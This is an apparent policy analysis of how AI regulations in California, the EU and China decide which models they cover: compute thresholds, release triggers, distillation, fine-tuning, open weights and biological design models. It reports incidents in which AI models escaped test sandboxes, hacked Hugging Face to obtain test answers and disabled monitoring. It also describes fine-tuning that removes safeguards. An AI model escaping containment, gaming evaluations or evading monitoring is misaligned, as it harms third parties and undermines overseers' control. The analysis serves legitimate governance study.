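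This is the strongest evidence so far against the American threshold. California, New York and Illinois chose 10^26 operations to identify models at the frontier, but Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has now advanced the frontier with models trained on less compute. If Anthropic counts operations as SB 53 does, those models aren't frontier models under California law, so it would not have to publish transparency reports on them or include them in its safety framework, even if a larger model makes it a large frontier developer.

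This is less of a problem for the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is at half the American threshold of 10^26 but five times the European one. "Considerably less" than 10^26 might in some cases mean less than 10^25, but nothing in the disclosure suggests that frontier models are trained with so little compute.

Anthropic did not give a total for any model. "Most" allows for exceptions, which could be the most capable models. Vladimir Nesov, who commented on the post by backslashN, considers the statement consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 operations. That is only a guess, but if it is right, the case against the threshold is considerably weaker, because the strongest models would still be above it.

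The company also didn't explain how it counted. Suppose it pre-trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, released it, and later used another 5 × 10^25 to turn it into a better one. The second model's total is 1.1 × 10^26 if the count includes the original pre-training and 5 × 10^25 if it includes only the new work. The total could also depend on whether the count includes compute used to generate synthetic data, or to train a larger model whose outputs helped train a smaller one. In 2024 Heim and Koessler could reasonably say that the exact counting method was not critical, because compute was growing about fourfold a year and a model near the threshold would soon have a successor far above it. But if developers can stay at the frontier with models just below the threshold, the counting method may determine whether the law applies.

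Outside estimates for other developers offer little to compare with Anthropic's statement. Epoch AI's list of models above the EU threshold ends before any of the models in question. McCandlish's remark gives some reason to think that Epoch's speculative estimate of more than 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 is too high. Nesov had independently guessed 3 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Opus 4 series and, after the disclosure, considered a figure about a quarter of that. Errors of that size can put a model on the wrong side of 10^26, so it is risky to assume that OpenAI, Google or xAI have stayed below the threshold just because Anthropic often has.

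The disclosure doesn't look like an attempt to escape regulation, because Anthropic has been calling since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, which would cover more of its own models.

### Lowering the threshold

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a legislature can change the number. Heim and Koessler recommended regular updates from the start and gave improving algorithms as a reason to lower the threshold over time.

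Lowering the threshold would work for a while. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train in December 2026, and that number falls sixfold each year, the threshold would have to drop to 10^25 by about March 2028 and to 10^24 by the summer of 2029 to keep covering it. California would need a new law each time, though the European Commission could act faster.

A falling threshold also covers ever smaller developers. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that machine-learning chips deliver twice as much computing power per dollar every 2.1 years. Combined with the sixfold improvement in methods, this cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of about eight a year. A capability that costs $70 million to train would cost about $1 million two years later. Universities and modest start-ups, which a compute threshold is supposed to leave alone, could afford that.

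Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise the threshold. Regulators may learn that models just above it pose little risk, or society may get better at handling attacks and failures. So better algorithms don't automatically justify a lower threshold. Regulators have to judge which of these changes is happening faster, and they can't tell from the count of operations.

Defenders of compute thresholds also argue that a threshold only has to select models for a closer look. That answers the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but a dangerous model below the threshold would still be missed.

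A defender of compute thresholds might still argue that a new dangerous capability will usually appear first in one of the largest models. The threshold would cover that model, and the tests would give some warning before models trained with less compute gained the same capability. This argument was convincing when the most advanced models were those trained with the most compute. Anthropic's disclosure weakens it for a threshold of 10^26, but it probably still holds for 10^25.

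Lower thresholds are harder for outsiders to check. A run of 10^26 operations takes 20,000 H100 chips almost four months at half their peak speed, and a company that rents out that many chips will know roughly what they are for. A run of 10^24 operations takes 1,000 of these chips a little over three weeks at the same speed. Many businesses rent that much computing for other purposes, so the chip owner could not infer much from the size of the order.

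## Systems that are dangerous before anyone outside can use them

Faster algorithms weaken compute thresholds, but a compute threshold can still apply before a model is released, while a public-service trigger cannot. How much this advantage matters depends on how much harm an unreleased model can do. Such a model can't help criminals who have no access to it, but thieves can steal it, testers can lose control of it, employees can misuse it, and the developer can use it to build its successors faster.

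### Harm without a public user

At two bytes per parameter, the example model's parameters make up a 400-gigabyte file, which fits on a portable hard drive, and one server with eight H100 chips has enough memory to run the model. A thief with that file doesn't need an account with the developer and doesn't have to get past the filters on its servers. Fine-tuning away the model's refusals would take a tiny fraction of the original training compute. Keeping the model off the market doesn't prevent any of this, and may make the model a more attractive target because nobody can buy access.

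Testers can lose control of a model because they give it hard tasks, and often tools, and a capable model may find a solution they didn't intend. *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, gives two examples. A researcher asked an early Mythos model from Anthropic to get out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did both, then went further and worked out a way to reach the wider internet. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a pre-release model after it left its isolated environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Testing can also be riskier than ordinary use, because testers may switch off the safeguards customers would face in order to find out the most a model can do.

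Employees can use a new model before customers can, sometimes with fewer filters. Nearly all of them will use it for ordinary work, but an employee with a grudge, or an outsider who had taken over an employee's account, could use it to attack computer systems. The recitals of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, mention several apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products. An insider with the same aim might have a stronger model and fewer obstacles.

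Internal use can also go wrong when no employee intends harm. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

Using a model for AI research causes harm less directly. It brings the next model sooner, so the developer and the government have less time to prepare for what that model can do. If a model also writes much of the code for its successor's training, its errors can end up in the successor.

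### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined test results for released and unreleased models, records of training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

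METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help.

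The size of the effect is much less certain. Depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 times the old pace, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times. It fell to 1.4 when the team included models from other companies. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may be weak evidence about messier work. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

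METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders can't check that evidence, which makes METR's conclusions harder to verify. But METR remained free to publish its main conclusions about risk, so the redactions don't suggest that Anthropic dictated them.

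Anthropic's own safety policy has a trigger for this kind of progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had done so, based on what it expects of future models rather than what it has observed in current ones.

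METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold by then. A trigger based on the pace of research therefore leaves more room for judgement than a release date or a count of operations, because Anthropic and METR could look at the same models and disagree about whether it had been met.

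China, the EU and the three American states have no trigger of this kind. SB 53 comes closest, because it requires summaries of risk assessments on internal use, by default every three months. If progress has doubled in speed, each three-month summary has to cover what used to be six months of progress. The requirement also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer.

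### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and data, disclosed that an automated attacker had broken into its systems and carried out more than 17,000 actions in a matter of hours. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a combination of its own models, which it had been testing internally.

One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was a more capable model that OpenAI later described as an internal-only research prototype, never intended for public release. KQED, citing Bloomberg, reports that there were three models in total.

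The test measured how good the models were at hacking. OpenAI had deliberately made them less likely to refuse such tasks, and it ran the test in an isolated environment. The models got out onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them, though nobody had told them to attack a real company.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own test. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity internally. OpenAI later found that the models had gained access to four accounts on four other online services during the incident, and to a few more during other tests. It deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access.

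For most models, a rule triggered by release applies too late to prevent an accident in testing. It would never have applied to this prototype, because OpenAI didn't plan to release it.

### A Chinese developer in the same position

If a Chinese company with no public service had run the same test with the same result, the Interim Measures would not have applied, regardless of how capable the prototype was or how much damage it did. The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public.

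Most leading Chinese developers run public chatbots, so a closer parallel is a company that tests a public model together with an unreleased one. The Measures would then cover the company's chatbot, and on a literal reading the company might also lose the exemption for its other work. But the Measures would probably not have required it to report a break-in to another company's servers, because Article 14's duty to inform the authorities concerns illegal content, and a break-in is not content in that sense. No article requires a developer to keep a model contained during a test.

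Other Chinese rules would have applied. The Cybersecurity Law protects networks whether or not the attacker uses AI. An ethics committee should have reviewed the project beforehand, though it could hardly have known that the models would escape. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which mentions such escapes, came out two months after the incident and isn't binding.

### The EU's market condition

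The EU's answer differs between the two models that OpenAI has described.

OpenAI had not placed the prototype on the EU market and did not intend to. If the models had taken personal data about Europeans, a regulator could try to apply the European Commission's rule on internal use that affects people's rights. But that rule seems aimed at deliberate uses, not at an accident in a test.

The Act's exemption for testing before release also makes the Act hard to apply to the prototype. The exemption's last sentence excludes testing in real-world conditions, and this test did end in the real world. But OpenAI had designed the test to run in an isolated environment, so a court would probably still treat it as a laboratory test. The Act very likely did not cover the prototype.

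GPT-5.6 Sol was presumably already on the market, since OpenAI describes only the other model as pre-release. The exemption for testing before release doesn't cover tests that a company runs afterwards. If Sol's training took more than 10^25 operations, as seems likely for such a capable model, OpenAI had to report serious incidents involving it.

It is debatable whether this incident meets the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Stealing test answers from a database does not clearly fit. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, fits better because it also covers reporting of serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the Code's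 deadlines vary with severity.

The EU's claim to a report therefore depends on a released model having taken part in the attack. If the prototype had carried out the same attack alone, OpenAI would probably not have had to report it to the AI Office. The office also could not enforce the rules until 2 August, so in July it could not have punished a failure to report.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

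California's SB 53 covers internal use, and OpenAI is based in San Francisco. Yet Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The reason could be the definition of a reportable incident, the treatment of safety evaluations, or the compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

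SB 53 requires a report only for a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature defined four kinds:

| Kind of incident | How the July events compare |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or changes to or theft of them, that leads to death or injury | No reported theft of parameters, death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | No reported harm on the necessary scale |
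| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there is no report of anyone hurt |
| A frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The listed causes include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The Hugging Face incident involved both, but nothing suggests the damage came near $1 billion.

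The first row of the table leaves another gap. If criminals stole the parameters of an unreleased frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft as such an incident until someone died or was injured, which might be months later. The exception is a theft that also falls into one of the other categories.

The last row comes closest to covering the July events, because it requires no harm. KQED's summary, that the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, leaves this category out. The category still requires the model to have used "deceptive techniques" against the developer. The models attacked software to escape the test environment, and it is doubtful whether that counts as deceiving OpenAI. A lawyer could argue that a model deceives its developer when it pretends to be an authorised user, but the more natural meaning is something like lying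 to a monitor or hiding its activity. The definition is therefore a strong but not conclusive explanation for why there was no duty to report.

The law's exclusion for safety evaluations is narrower than KQED suggests when it says that the law expressly excludes the kind OpenAI was running. The exclusion applies only to the category about deception, and only to behaviour within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks, not to see whether the models would deceive the company or escape. The other three categories make no exception for evaluations, so if a model kills someone after getting out of a test, the developer still has to report it. The evaluation clause can therefore explain the lack of a report only if the models deceived OpenAI and a court read "this behavior" broadly enough to include the escape.

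The compute threshold alone could be a sufficient reason. The duty to report deliberately covers only frontier models. A California State Assembly analysis lists the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold among several changes that the bill's sponsors made to address opponents' concerns.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in December 2026 that California's review of its AI safety laws, published the month before, points to this explanation. The state's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), gives some support to more than one explanation. It reports a recommendation to expand incident reporting, which would make sense if the definition is too narrow, and another to set baseline standards for all AI companies, which would make sense if the law leaves out too many models.

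OpenAI's account gives no training compute for any of the models. The threshold could explain the lack of a report only if every model was trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, because a single frontier model would bring the incident within the reporting rule. Anthropic's disclosure makes this more plausible than it would have seemed a year ago, but it does not cover OpenAI's models.

The definition of an incident is therefore the explanation best supported by the public evidence. The compute threshold may also have been an obstacle, in which case correcting the definition alone would not have produced a report. A shorter deadline would not have helped, because a deadline matters only if there is a duty to report. New York's law gives developers 72 hours, according to CSIS, while California's allows 15 days.

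SB 53's rules on safety frameworks also applied to the prototype only if its training used more than 10^26 operations. In that case, OpenAI's framework had to cover internal use of the prototype, and the state could seek up to $1 million for each violation if the company had failed to follow the framework.

The compute threshold matters less for whistleblowers because the part of SB 53 that protects them has its own definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, which refer to foundation models and not just frontier models. An employee whose job at a frontier developer includes managing such risks could therefore be protected when warning the attorney general about a smaller model. The employee would still need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger.

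*Trust but Verify* explains that SB 53 is meant to give the government evidence about AI risks while the technology is still changing. The July incident would have been very useful evidence. Instead, the public learned of it because Hugging Face detected the attack and both companies chose to publish what they knew. KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures by then, and nobody can tell from other companies' silence whether they had any. Even a mandatory report to California would have been confidential.

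### California's lawsuit under general law

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta had begun an investigation after the attack, which he now calls "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

According to Boone's report, the suit's two main claims are that OpenAI created a public nuisance by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that its promises about safety and security were deceptive. Public nuisance is a long-established legal concept for conduct that endangers or interferes with the community. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged conduct. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified,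 and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

These claims don't depend on whether OpenAI released the prototype or how many operations it took to train, so general law can cover a model that meets none of the AI-specific triggers. By its terms, SB 53 adds to duties under other laws and does not limit existing remedies, so a developer can't argue that complying with it protects against such a suit.

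It does so slowly, however. Bonta sued nearly four months after OpenAI's announcement, and the state still has to prove its case. A nuisance claim doesn't specify in advance which tests need stronger containment, or require a developer to tell the state about an escape that nobody outside the company has noticed. The attorney general could investigate this escape because it was already public.

Criminal law is hard to apply for a different reason. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the federal computer crime statute. But that comparison depends on intent, and OpenAI says nobody intended the attack, so prosecutors would struggle to find a person to charge.

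### The case for exempting research

The incident doesn't show that lawmakers should regulate all research. Developers need room to try things that may fail, and testing for dangerous abilities is some of their most useful work. If every test of an unreleased model required a filing or a licence, companies might run fewer tests and learn about their models' abilities only after release. A university group that trains a small model to study deception would have more trouble with the paperwork than OpenAI would.

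The incident supports part of this argument. OpenAI says that the stricter controls it introduced afterwards slowed its research. But the company that caused the danger now bears some of the burden that fell in July on Hugging Face, which had to detect, stop and investigate an attack from someone else's experiment. Having to report an escape is also far less burdensome than having to get permission for each test. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

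A more serious concern is that details of an unreleased model could help competitors catch up or show attackers which company has something worth stealing. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment to avoid helping competitors, and METR's description of the redactions shows how hard it can be to say what a company is withholding without revealing it.

A company can report to the government without publishing anything. SB 53 keeps such reports out of the public records and allows only officials with a specific need to know to see reports on internal use. Officials could still leak the reports, and hackers could steal them from government systems, but a regulator can ask for a short description of an escape without collecting the model's design or parameters. The owners of the attacked systems need to know what happened in any case.

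The failures of most research still stay in the laboratory, which used to be the strongest reason to exempt research from regulation. If an experimental chatbot gives its testers bad advice, they can ignore it. But the models in the July test could attack other computers, and the isolated environment didn't contain them. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part and could do nothing about the risk beforehand except maintain its own defences.

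A supporter of the exemption could reply that the damage was modest and the test unusual, since OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals on purpose and by late July had found no other activity of similar severity. Better containment might also have prevented the incident without any change to the law. However, the damage was limited partly because the models were only trying to get the answers to a test, and developers will have to repeat such tests as models become better at hacking. When the California governor's office announced the review in November, it referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

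The case for the exemption is good for rules about the content a model produces for the public, since an unreleased model has no public audience, and for small experiments with models that could do little harm if they got out. The case is weak for duties to contain a highly capable model, protect its parameters and report an escape, because those duties concern people who may be at risk without ever using the model.

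## Small, specialised, modified and openly released models

The models that broke into Hugging Face came from one of the world's richest AI companies. Universities, small firms and individuals can also produce dangerous systems, often by building on a model that someone else has already trained. They may use too little compute to reach any threshold, and they may publish the model as a file instead of running it as a service.

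### Biological design models

A biological design model learns from DNA or protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. The Arc Institute and its partners trained one such model, Evo 2, on 9.3 trillion tokens of DNA from every domain of life. It can predict the effects of mutations and write sequences as long as a small bacterium's genome. These capabilities could help someone design a vaccine or a pathogen.

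*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, estimates the training compute of Evo 2 and two large protein models. All three exceed 10^23 operations, the reporting threshold for biological sequence models in the former US executive order. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* used that threshold to identify the models likely to need disclosure. The three models are well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and California's for frontier models.

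| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the former US line of 10^23 | Share of the EU's 10^25 | Share of California's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | 2.25 × 10^24 | 22 times | 22% | 2% |
| ESM3 | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 times | 11% | 1% |
| xTrimo | 100 billion | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times | 6% | 0.6% |

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which covers 1,196 models, finds that the largest biological training runs are still about 100 times smaller than those at the frontier of AI. It also concludes that the field's progress depends more on data than on compute, so growth in compute may not close the gap soon. Size is also a poor guide to usefulness, since purpose-built tools still beat large biological models on specific tasks, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*.

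Experts disagree about how dangerous these models are. McPhillips (2026) reported in *AI creates 16 new viruses from scratch, showing promise and drawing warnings* that scientists had used an AI program to create viruses that differ from any known in nature and target specific hosts. This is far from designing a virus that could start a pandemic. The experts whom NTI consulted a few months earlier thought the tools were improving steadily but not changing fundamentally, and the large models still struggled to predict how mutations affect viruses.

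Safeguards are rare outside frontier language models. Epoch AI found them in 95 per cent of the frontier language models in its database but only 1.4 per cent of the other models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that a biological model also can't refuse a request, because it has no representation of what the user intends. The Evo 2 team therefore left viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of the training data. When the team tried to generate proteins from human viruses with the model, the results were close to random. But the team warns that further training for a specific task could undo this protection.

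The EU excludes these models mainly because of the kind of output they produce, rather than their training compute. The European Commission ties its test of generality to language, which lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason. In its view, no other kind of output gives such a wide range of abilities. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, conclude that ESM3 therefore appears to escape meaningful regulation under the Act.

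They judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective, and they cite other researchers who think such tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. They also state that even the smallest ESM3, which anyone can download, took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train. Brixi and colleagues give that number for the largest version, which is far more plausible. The standard estimate for the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens, is about 6.5 × 10^21. On that estimate, the downloadable version would have been below even the former US threshold for biological models.

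The legal argument doesn't depend on that number. A recital of the Act mentions lower barriers to developing weapons as a systemic risk, and Annex XIII, which contains the criteria for designation, names biological sequences as a type of input and output. But the Commission can designate only models that are already general-purpose. The mention of biological sequences therefore supports designating a broad model that also handles DNA, but not ESM3, unless a wide range of tasks within biology counts as generality.

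Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to adopt that reading, designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines to match. Revising the guidelines alone would bring only the lighter duties, since the known models are below 10^25. Amending the Act so that the Commission could designate any sufficiently dangerous model, general or not, would be more robust but take much longer. The EU could also add biological models to its export controls on dual-use goods, but this would do little about misuse inside the Union.

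Evo 2 would need about 44 times its training compute to pass California's threshold, and it would also have to count as a foundation model "designed for generality of output".

China's trigger, public launch, could cover a model of this kind at any size. The Arc Institute offers Evo 2 both as a download and through a simple web page. A Chinese institute that opened such a page to the public would probably be providing a generative AI service. But its duties would mainly concern illegal content and users' data, and it would be unlikely to need a security assessment, because a DNA generator has so little influence on public opinion.

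### Distilled models

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can learn from answers the teacher writes or from the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next token. It can acquire much of the teacher's skill in the areas the examples cover, at a fraction of the cost, and may be small enough to run on a laptop, where nobody monitors its use.

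Distillation is one reason why small models have improved so quickly. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to score 35 per cent on a set of benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. Some of that fall may not reflect real gains in capability, because developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks. The study also doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of other improvements.

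Puri, a researcher at the policy research organisation RAND, then estimated the computing needed to run campaigns of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and fake images with models below 30 billion parameters. Ten Nvidia V100s, an old type of chip, would be enough for any one of these campaigns and cost only a few thousand dollars in total second-hand. These harms are mostly less severe than the weapons and major cyberattacks that are the standard for "dangerous" here. The study supports the claim that capable models are getting cheap to run more strongly than the claim that small models can already cause a catastrophe.

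Under the EU guidelines, the compute that trained the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total, but the compute that generated the training text does. The 20-billion-parameter student of the example model came to 2.6 × 10^24 operations on this basis. Several details of the rule could change that result:

- If the developer published the 5 trillion tokens of generated text, the compute behind them would no longer count, and the total would fall to 6 × 10^23.
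- If the developer bought the text from another company, it would have to estimate the compute without knowing the size of the teacher, which companies with closed models seldom reveal.
- If the developer made the student by cutting the teacher down and retraining what was left, the teacher's compute would probably count after all, because the European Commission includes the training behind any existing parameters that go into a new model.

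In the last case, the teacher's 2.4 × 10^25 operations would count towards the student's total, and the student would come under the presumption of systemic risk. A student trained from scratch on the teacher's answers would not, even if it were equally capable. This gives developers who want to avoid the stricter duties a reason to train from scratch.

It is also unclear whether a student that a company distils from its own model counts as a new model. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell one model from the next, and they treat a provider's further development of a model as part of the same model. On a broad reading, the teacher's duties would extend to the student. But a separate rule excluding the teacher's compute would then have little point, so a company could reasonably argue for the narrower reading.

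*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later modifications that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". It doesn't mention the teacher models used in distillation. The better view is that only the student's compute counts, because a student trained from scratch has its own parameters and its own original run, and distillation leaves the teacher unchanged. A lawyer could still argue that distillation modifies the teacher.

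Suppose the developer of the successor model, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, uses it to teach the same 20-billion-parameter student. Generating 5 trillion tokens takes 5 × 10^24 operations, and training the student takes another 6 × 10^23. Even with both included, the student has less than 6 per cent of the compute of a frontier model. New York's original bill had a rule for distilled models, but it applied only to those whose own compute cost more than $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, training this student costs about $700,000, so the rule would probably not have covered it either.

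Counting the teacher's compute in full would catch some dangerous students that are now missed, but it would also catch far more harmless ones, which is a good reason not to do it. A tiny model that had learned from the successor to suggest recipes would be assigned 1.2 × 10^26 operations and classed as a frontier model. Developers might also struggle to say which teachers had contributed to their data, because AI-written text is now common on the internet.

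China's trigger avoids the problem because it does not depend on where a model's abilities come from. A public chatbot running on a distilled model is covered like any other. A developer that copied a rival's answers without permission might also breach Article 7 of the Interim Measures, which requires lawful sources of data, but such a breach would not show how dangerous the distilled model is.

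### Models that someone else has fine-tuned

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning can undo this training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that fine-tuning has already removed safeguards from open-weight models and restored access to hazardous information about pandemic agents.

Fine-tuning an openly released model can take very little compute. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, took an estimated 3.64 × 10^25 operations to train. Fine-tuning all its parameters on 100 million tokens takes 2.4 × 10^20 operations and costs about $270 at $2 per chip-hour. Under the EU's one-third rule, a modifier would have to use about 50,000 times as much compute before the amount suggested that it had become a provider.

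Someone who removed a model's safeguards and sold the result could still count as a provider under the EU's underlying test of significant change. A criminal who kept the modified model for private use would not count as one, because the model would not reach the market.

However, the original provider may have a duty. The European Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, most obviously the removal of safeguards. The provider of a systemic-risk model would then have to consider that removal before publishing the parameters. The Act requires no such assessment for models below 10^25 FLOP, so possibly nobody has to consider the risk.

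Customers can also fine-tune some closed models through the developer's interface without holding the parameters. The Commission suggests that the original provider may then count as the modifier, because it controls the parameters. This is sensible, since the provider can inspect the training examples and refuse to run the fine-tuning.

California reaches a similar result for frontier models. A person who spends $270 on fine-tuning isn't a frontier developer. But SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for "modification", and its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's deployment of a frontier model. A large frontier developer that publishes a frontier model's parameters should therefore address foreseeable modifications in its safety framework. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with well under 10^26 operations, so this duty doesn't apply to it.

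In China, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider by offering the modified model to the public, even if the fine-tuning cost almost nothing. A public chatbot without safeguards is the kind of system the Interim Measures were meant to control. The Measures do not apply to someone who fine-tunes a model at home and uses it alone, because that person is not providing a service.

Regulation of modified models is weakest for biological models. Epoch AI's database includes 253 biological models that build on an earlier model, 58 of them on the ESM-2 family of protein models. The EU's rules on modification don't apply if neither the original nor the modified model is general-purpose.

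### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy them, and the developer can no longer watch how people use the model, block an abusive customer or withdraw it.

Under the Interim Measures, the developer's position depends on whether publishing a file counts as providing a service. The Measures don't mention open weights, but one could argue that it does, since Article 22 defines providers to include those offering services "through programmable interfaces and other means", and a free download is available to the public.

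But the duties are written for providers that have a continuing relationship with users. A provider must sign agreements with registered users, protect the records of what they do, keep the service stable and act against those who use it illegally. A developer that only publishes weights has no registered users and no records, and it can't suspend anyone. The exemption for organisations that develop the technology without providing a service also fits this developer quite well. On the wording alone, publishing weights is probably not a service to the public, though a regulator who wanted to cover it could rely on the words "other means".

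If the developer of an openly released model also runs a chatbot, China's rules cover it as the chatbot's provider. Any security assessment would concern the chatbot with the company's filters in place, but the downloaded model lacks those filters. Someone who uses the downloaded model to run a public chatbot in China also becomes a provider, but someone who uses it to attack computers or to serve customers in Brazil does not.

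EU law is much clearer about open release. Uploading a general-purpose model to a public repository for download in the Union places it on the market, and the provider is the developer, not the company that hosts the repository. Because the AI Act applies only to commercial activity, a university that publishes a model purely for research may be outside it. This possible exemption matters most in biology because universities produce the vast majority of the publicly documented models there, according to Epoch AI.

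Providers of open models below the systemic-risk class don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. A model qualifies for these exemptions only if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it free of charge. A licence that limits use to research, or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, doesn't qualify, but the European Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

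The exemption ends when the model becomes a systemic-risk model. The compute threshold is therefore especially important for open models, because it determines whether the developer has to assess the risks of a release that it can't reverse. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Brixi and colleagues put its training compute at 3.28 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU threshold. Llama 3.1 405B has fewer parameters but uses all of them for every token, and it is above the threshold. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a dangerous model from the market, but that won't delete copies already downloaded.

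In California, publishing a model's weights counts as deployment, because SB 53 covers making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The law has no exemption for open models. If the successor's developer published the model's weights, it would have to publish a transparency report by the same day, just as it would if it launched a chatbot. It would not have to publish a report for a model the size of DeepSeek V3, which was trained with about 3 per cent of the compute needed to trigger the requirement.

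### Harmless systems that the triggers catch

Two people in Chengdu who launch a recipe chatbot are providers under the Interim Measures. They need user agreements, a way to handle complaints and a procedure for illegal content. They can probably avoid filing, since recipes have little to do with public opinion. Article 3 also provides for "tolerant and cautious" supervision that varies with the type of service. Covering such a small service is plainly a mistake if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, but it makes more sense if the aim is to regulate what chatbots tell the public, because a bad recipe can cause food poisoning.

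The EU's AI Act presumes that Llama 3.1 405B has high-impact capabilities because its training used 3.64 × 10^25 operations, although much better models have appeared since 2024. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer could now train an equally capable model with roughly 5 × 10^23 operations. That developer would have only the lighter duties, while the provider of Llama 3.1 405B would have the full set.

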